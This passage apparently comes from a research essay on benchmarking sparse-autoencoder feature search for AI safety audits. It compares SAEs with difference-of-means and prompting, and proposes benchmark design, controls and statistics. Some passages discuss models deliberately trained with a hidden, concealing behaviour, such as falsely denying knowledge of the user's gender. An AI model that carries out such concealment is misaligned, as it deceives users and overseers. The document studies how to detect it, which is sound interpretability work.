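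For safety auditors, the bigger limit is the choice of concepts. Clinical symptoms and drug dosing are the closest to safety, but neither involves misconduct by the model. Deception also has less clear boundaries than Portuguese, because people can disagree about whether a misleading answer is deceptive. An agent's score on this benchmark is useful evidence of how well it searches for topics and languages in one model, but weak evidence of how well it searches for deception.

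### SAEs against simpler methods

The best feature search could still perform worse than a method that uses no SAE. *AxBench* (2025) drew attention to this with a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering towards them. One of its baselines, difference of means, finds a single direction for a concept without an SAE, by subtracting the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it.

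| Method | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by its text description | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 |

Most of the SAE's disadvantage came from how the feature was chosen. Choosing it with labelled examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap, which is good evidence for ranking features with a contrast set rather than by their descriptions. On steering, however, SAE features scored 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while prompting the model scored 0.894.

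In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better steering from SAEs on the same benchmark. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and compared every feature with every tag. They ranked the pairs by a version of F1 that treats all tags as equally common, then kept up to 50 pairs per forum after removing rare tags and any features that had little effect on output. Prompting still worked better, but on several forums steering with these features did about as well as AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute.

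This result shows that poor feature selection explains part of AxBench's low SAE score, but the two tests are not directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each feature, while AxBench used one strength for all. They also kept only the tags that features matched best. An auditor can't do that, because the audit question is fixed and the dictionary may represent it badly.

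A newer benchmark, *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), tests concepts that have many possible values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. It compares ten methods on six such concepts and four models. Each method identifies a region of the model's activations that should represent the concept. The team samples points from the region, moves the model's activation towards them and has a language model judge the replies. To score well, the replies must express the concept, stay fluent, follow the instruction and cover many values, so a method that makes the model mention only dogs would score poorly on animals.

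The next table gives average scores for Gemma 3 1B, again from 0 to 2.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 |
| SAE, using the best-matching features | 0.99 |
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's average activation | 1.39 |
| Difference of means between pairs of values | 1.59 |

The SAE did worse than random points around the right centre. But this is weak evidence about the features themselves, because the SAE method had no centre to start from. Appapogu and colleagues found that removing the centre from other methods also lowered their scores substantially. The sampling may have lowered the SAE's score too, since it gives features negative values about half the time, which never happens in the SAE's own code. A fairer test would sample positive feature values around the same centre.

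The random-points result is specific to this small model, as the same control did much worse on the other three models. Prompting also did better on larger models, where no method consistently beat it. None of the six concepts is a safety behaviour. The diversity score would suit a safety behaviour such as deception, though, since a feature that makes a model omit facts covers only part of deception.

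### A known behaviour is not a known feature

A safety benchmark can use models that researchers have trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as denying that they know the user's gender. The researchers know which questions should trigger the behaviour and can compare the model with its original version, but they may not know what an auditor should find.

Two models that give identical replies could have different correct answers in a feature retrieval benchmark, because training specifies what a model does but not how it does it. Suppose the original model already has one feature for the user's gender and another for polite refusals. Training could connect the two without creating a feature for concealment. Both features would then contribute to the behaviour, but neither would represent deception. Training could also spread the change over hundreds of directions, or use a direction that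 the SAE never learned.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) uses artificial activations that are sparse sums of 16,384 known directions, so the right answer is certain. This is a good way to check whether a score works at all, but the directions have no meaning in language, so nobody can search them for deception.

With a real language model, researchers have to judge features by experiment. The known behaviour makes this much easier because it gives them reliable examples and a clear outcome to measure. If ablating a feature makes the model admit that it knows the user's gender, and ablating similar random features does not, the feature is relevant by the causal grade. Several features may pass this test, and the benchmark should count all of them as relevant.

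### Different dictionaries for the same model

Judgements apply only to the dictionary that the judges examined. If researchers retrain the SAE, the number 500 will refer to a different feature, and the new dictionary may not contain the old feature.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how many features recur when the amount of training data changes. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from five million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Yet the SAE trained on the least data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on the most, so good reconstruction doesn't indicate that the features will recur.

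That experiment varied the data but not the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite work that suggests a milder interpretation, in which the unstable features contribute little and together cover similar parts of the activations in each training run. If so, an auditor might find the same information divided into features differently.

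Chanin shows that a benchmark's conclusions can depend on the random seed used in training. He trained four similar variants of an SAE from three seeds each, and on nine of 34 metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed. Two families of tests ablate the features most associated with a concept. When they ablated 500 features, their scores fell as training continued. The most reliable test used 113 datasets, while the standard version of that test used five, so a broad set of queries probably helps more than a complicated score.

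A feature benchmark should include at least three SAEs that differ only in their seed. Researchers should judge each SAE separately, then report both the average score and how much it varies. If a method finds good features in only one SAE, its success may be due to chance. Comparing which deceptive replies the top features cover in each SAE is also useful, since different features can cover the same replies.

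### A design for a safety benchmark

Buckley's work on the accuracy of retrieval measures supports the rule that an experiment needs at least 25 queries and preferably 50. A benchmark that reports separately on deception, bias and harm therefore needs at least 75, with 25 for each subject. Measures that use only the top few results, such as P@10, need more. Each query should describe one behaviour and set a testable criterion, such as "ablating the feature lowers the rate of false denials by at least five percentage points".

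**Models.** Some queries should use models trained to have a hidden behaviour, and others should use ordinary models that sometimes misbehave without such training. The benchmark should include several base models, because a method may depend on properties specific to one. For each model trained to have a hidden behaviour, researchers should also provide the version from before that training.

**Judgements.** The pool for each query could contain the top 100 features from each of five methods, plus 100 chosen at random from the rest of the dictionary. Two judges who don't know where a feature came from should grade it on new prompts, recording the behavioural, predictive and causal results separately. With 75 queries and three dictionaries, this could mean 135,000 features to judge, or 2,250 hours at one minute each. Automatic tests can remove clear failures first, as long as people check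 a sample of the removed features.

A benchmark should include queries with no correct answer, because a ranking always has a first item and a method should be able to report that it found nothing. The original models can provide such queries. If a model never falsely denies knowing something, ablating a feature can't lower its rate of false denials, so no feature meets the example criterion. Chanin's artificial data can provide others. His SAEs have room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 known directions, and some of his tasks involve searching for directions that the SAE probably has no feature for. The benchmark should report how often a method correctly returns nothing and how often it returns nothing for a query that has an answer.

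Some test prompts should cover domains and languages that the search did not. If the search uses English conversations about finance, the test could include prompts about medicine or law and prompts in other languages. Similarly, Appapogu and colleagues held out whole categories, such as all mammals, and tested whether a method still covered the concept. For deception, researchers could hold out all lies by omission.

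### Controls

A high score means little until researchers know what a much simpler method would have scored. The following controls address different explanations.

| Control | How to run it | What it means if the control does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Choose features that fire about as often as the top-ranked ones | Any features of that frequency would have passed |
| Random dictionary | Replace the SAE's directions with random ones, keeping its size and sparsity | The result doesn't depend on what the SAE learned |
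| Shuffled labels | Swap "deceptive" and "honest" at random within pairs, then rank again | The ranking fits chance patterns in the contrast set |
| Difference of means | Find one direction from the same examples, without an SAE | The SAE adds no accuracy for detection or steering |

Difference of means returns a direction, not a list of features, so it has no P@*k*. Researchers can instead compare how well it and the top-ranked features detect new lies or change how often the model lies. If it succeeds where every feature ranking fails, the model's activations contain useful information that the dictionary lacks or the searches missed. If it does as well as the features, an auditor may still prefer the features because they are easier to read, but the benchmark then has to test whether the features help people understand the model better.

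For steering, Tan and colleagues use a random direction of the same length as the feature's direction and apply it at the same strength. They subtract the random direction's effect if it is larger than the unsteered model's score.

### What to report

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when relevant features are rare. Suppose two judges each mark 5% of features as relevant, and they agree on 92% of all features. Two people marking at random at those rates would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

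$$\kappa=\frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx 0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these judges barely agree. Researchers should also check automatic judges against human judgments. Jørgensen and Hansen found that AxBench's judge sometimes scored replies zero even though they clearly contained the concept.

Researchers should calculate confidence intervals over queries, because the aim is to know whether a method will work on the next audit question. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.05 on average over 50 queries, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 across queries. The 95% interval is about −0.01 to 0.11, so B could still be as good. The ranges that Tan and colleagues report instead measure how much an agent's average changes when it repeats the same 20 tasks. If several queries use the same trained model, they are likely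 to succeed or fail together, so the calculation should treat them as a group.

Random choices in the evaluation add further noise. Chanin ran each test five times on an unchanged SAE. He estimates that a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it exceeds about 3.9 times the standard deviation between runs. For one ablation test with an average score of 0.094, the difference would have to exceed 0.083. Agents' choices also vary between runs. In SAEScientist-Bench, each agent chose the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of the tasks, and keeping the best of three steering scores for each task would have raised the agents' averages by 4 to 15 points. A benchmark should therefore report the average score across runs rather than the best.

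The organisers should keep some concepts secret until researchers have finalised their methods. Testing on new texts about a familiar concept is not enough, because someone may have tuned a threshold or steering strength to that concept. The organisers should also replace the secret queries from time to time, since repeated submissions gradually reveal which features score well.

Finally, the benchmark should report the resources each method uses, including model passes, generated replies, judge requests and hours of human reading. In SAEScientist-Bench, an average investigation used about eight requests and 82 probe texts, in addition to the compute for running the agent. Attribution takes little compute, but someone has to write the contrast set first. Comparing methods at the same total resource use would show whether an agent's extra work finds more relevant features than an auditor could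 find by reading further down a list that took fewer resources to produce.
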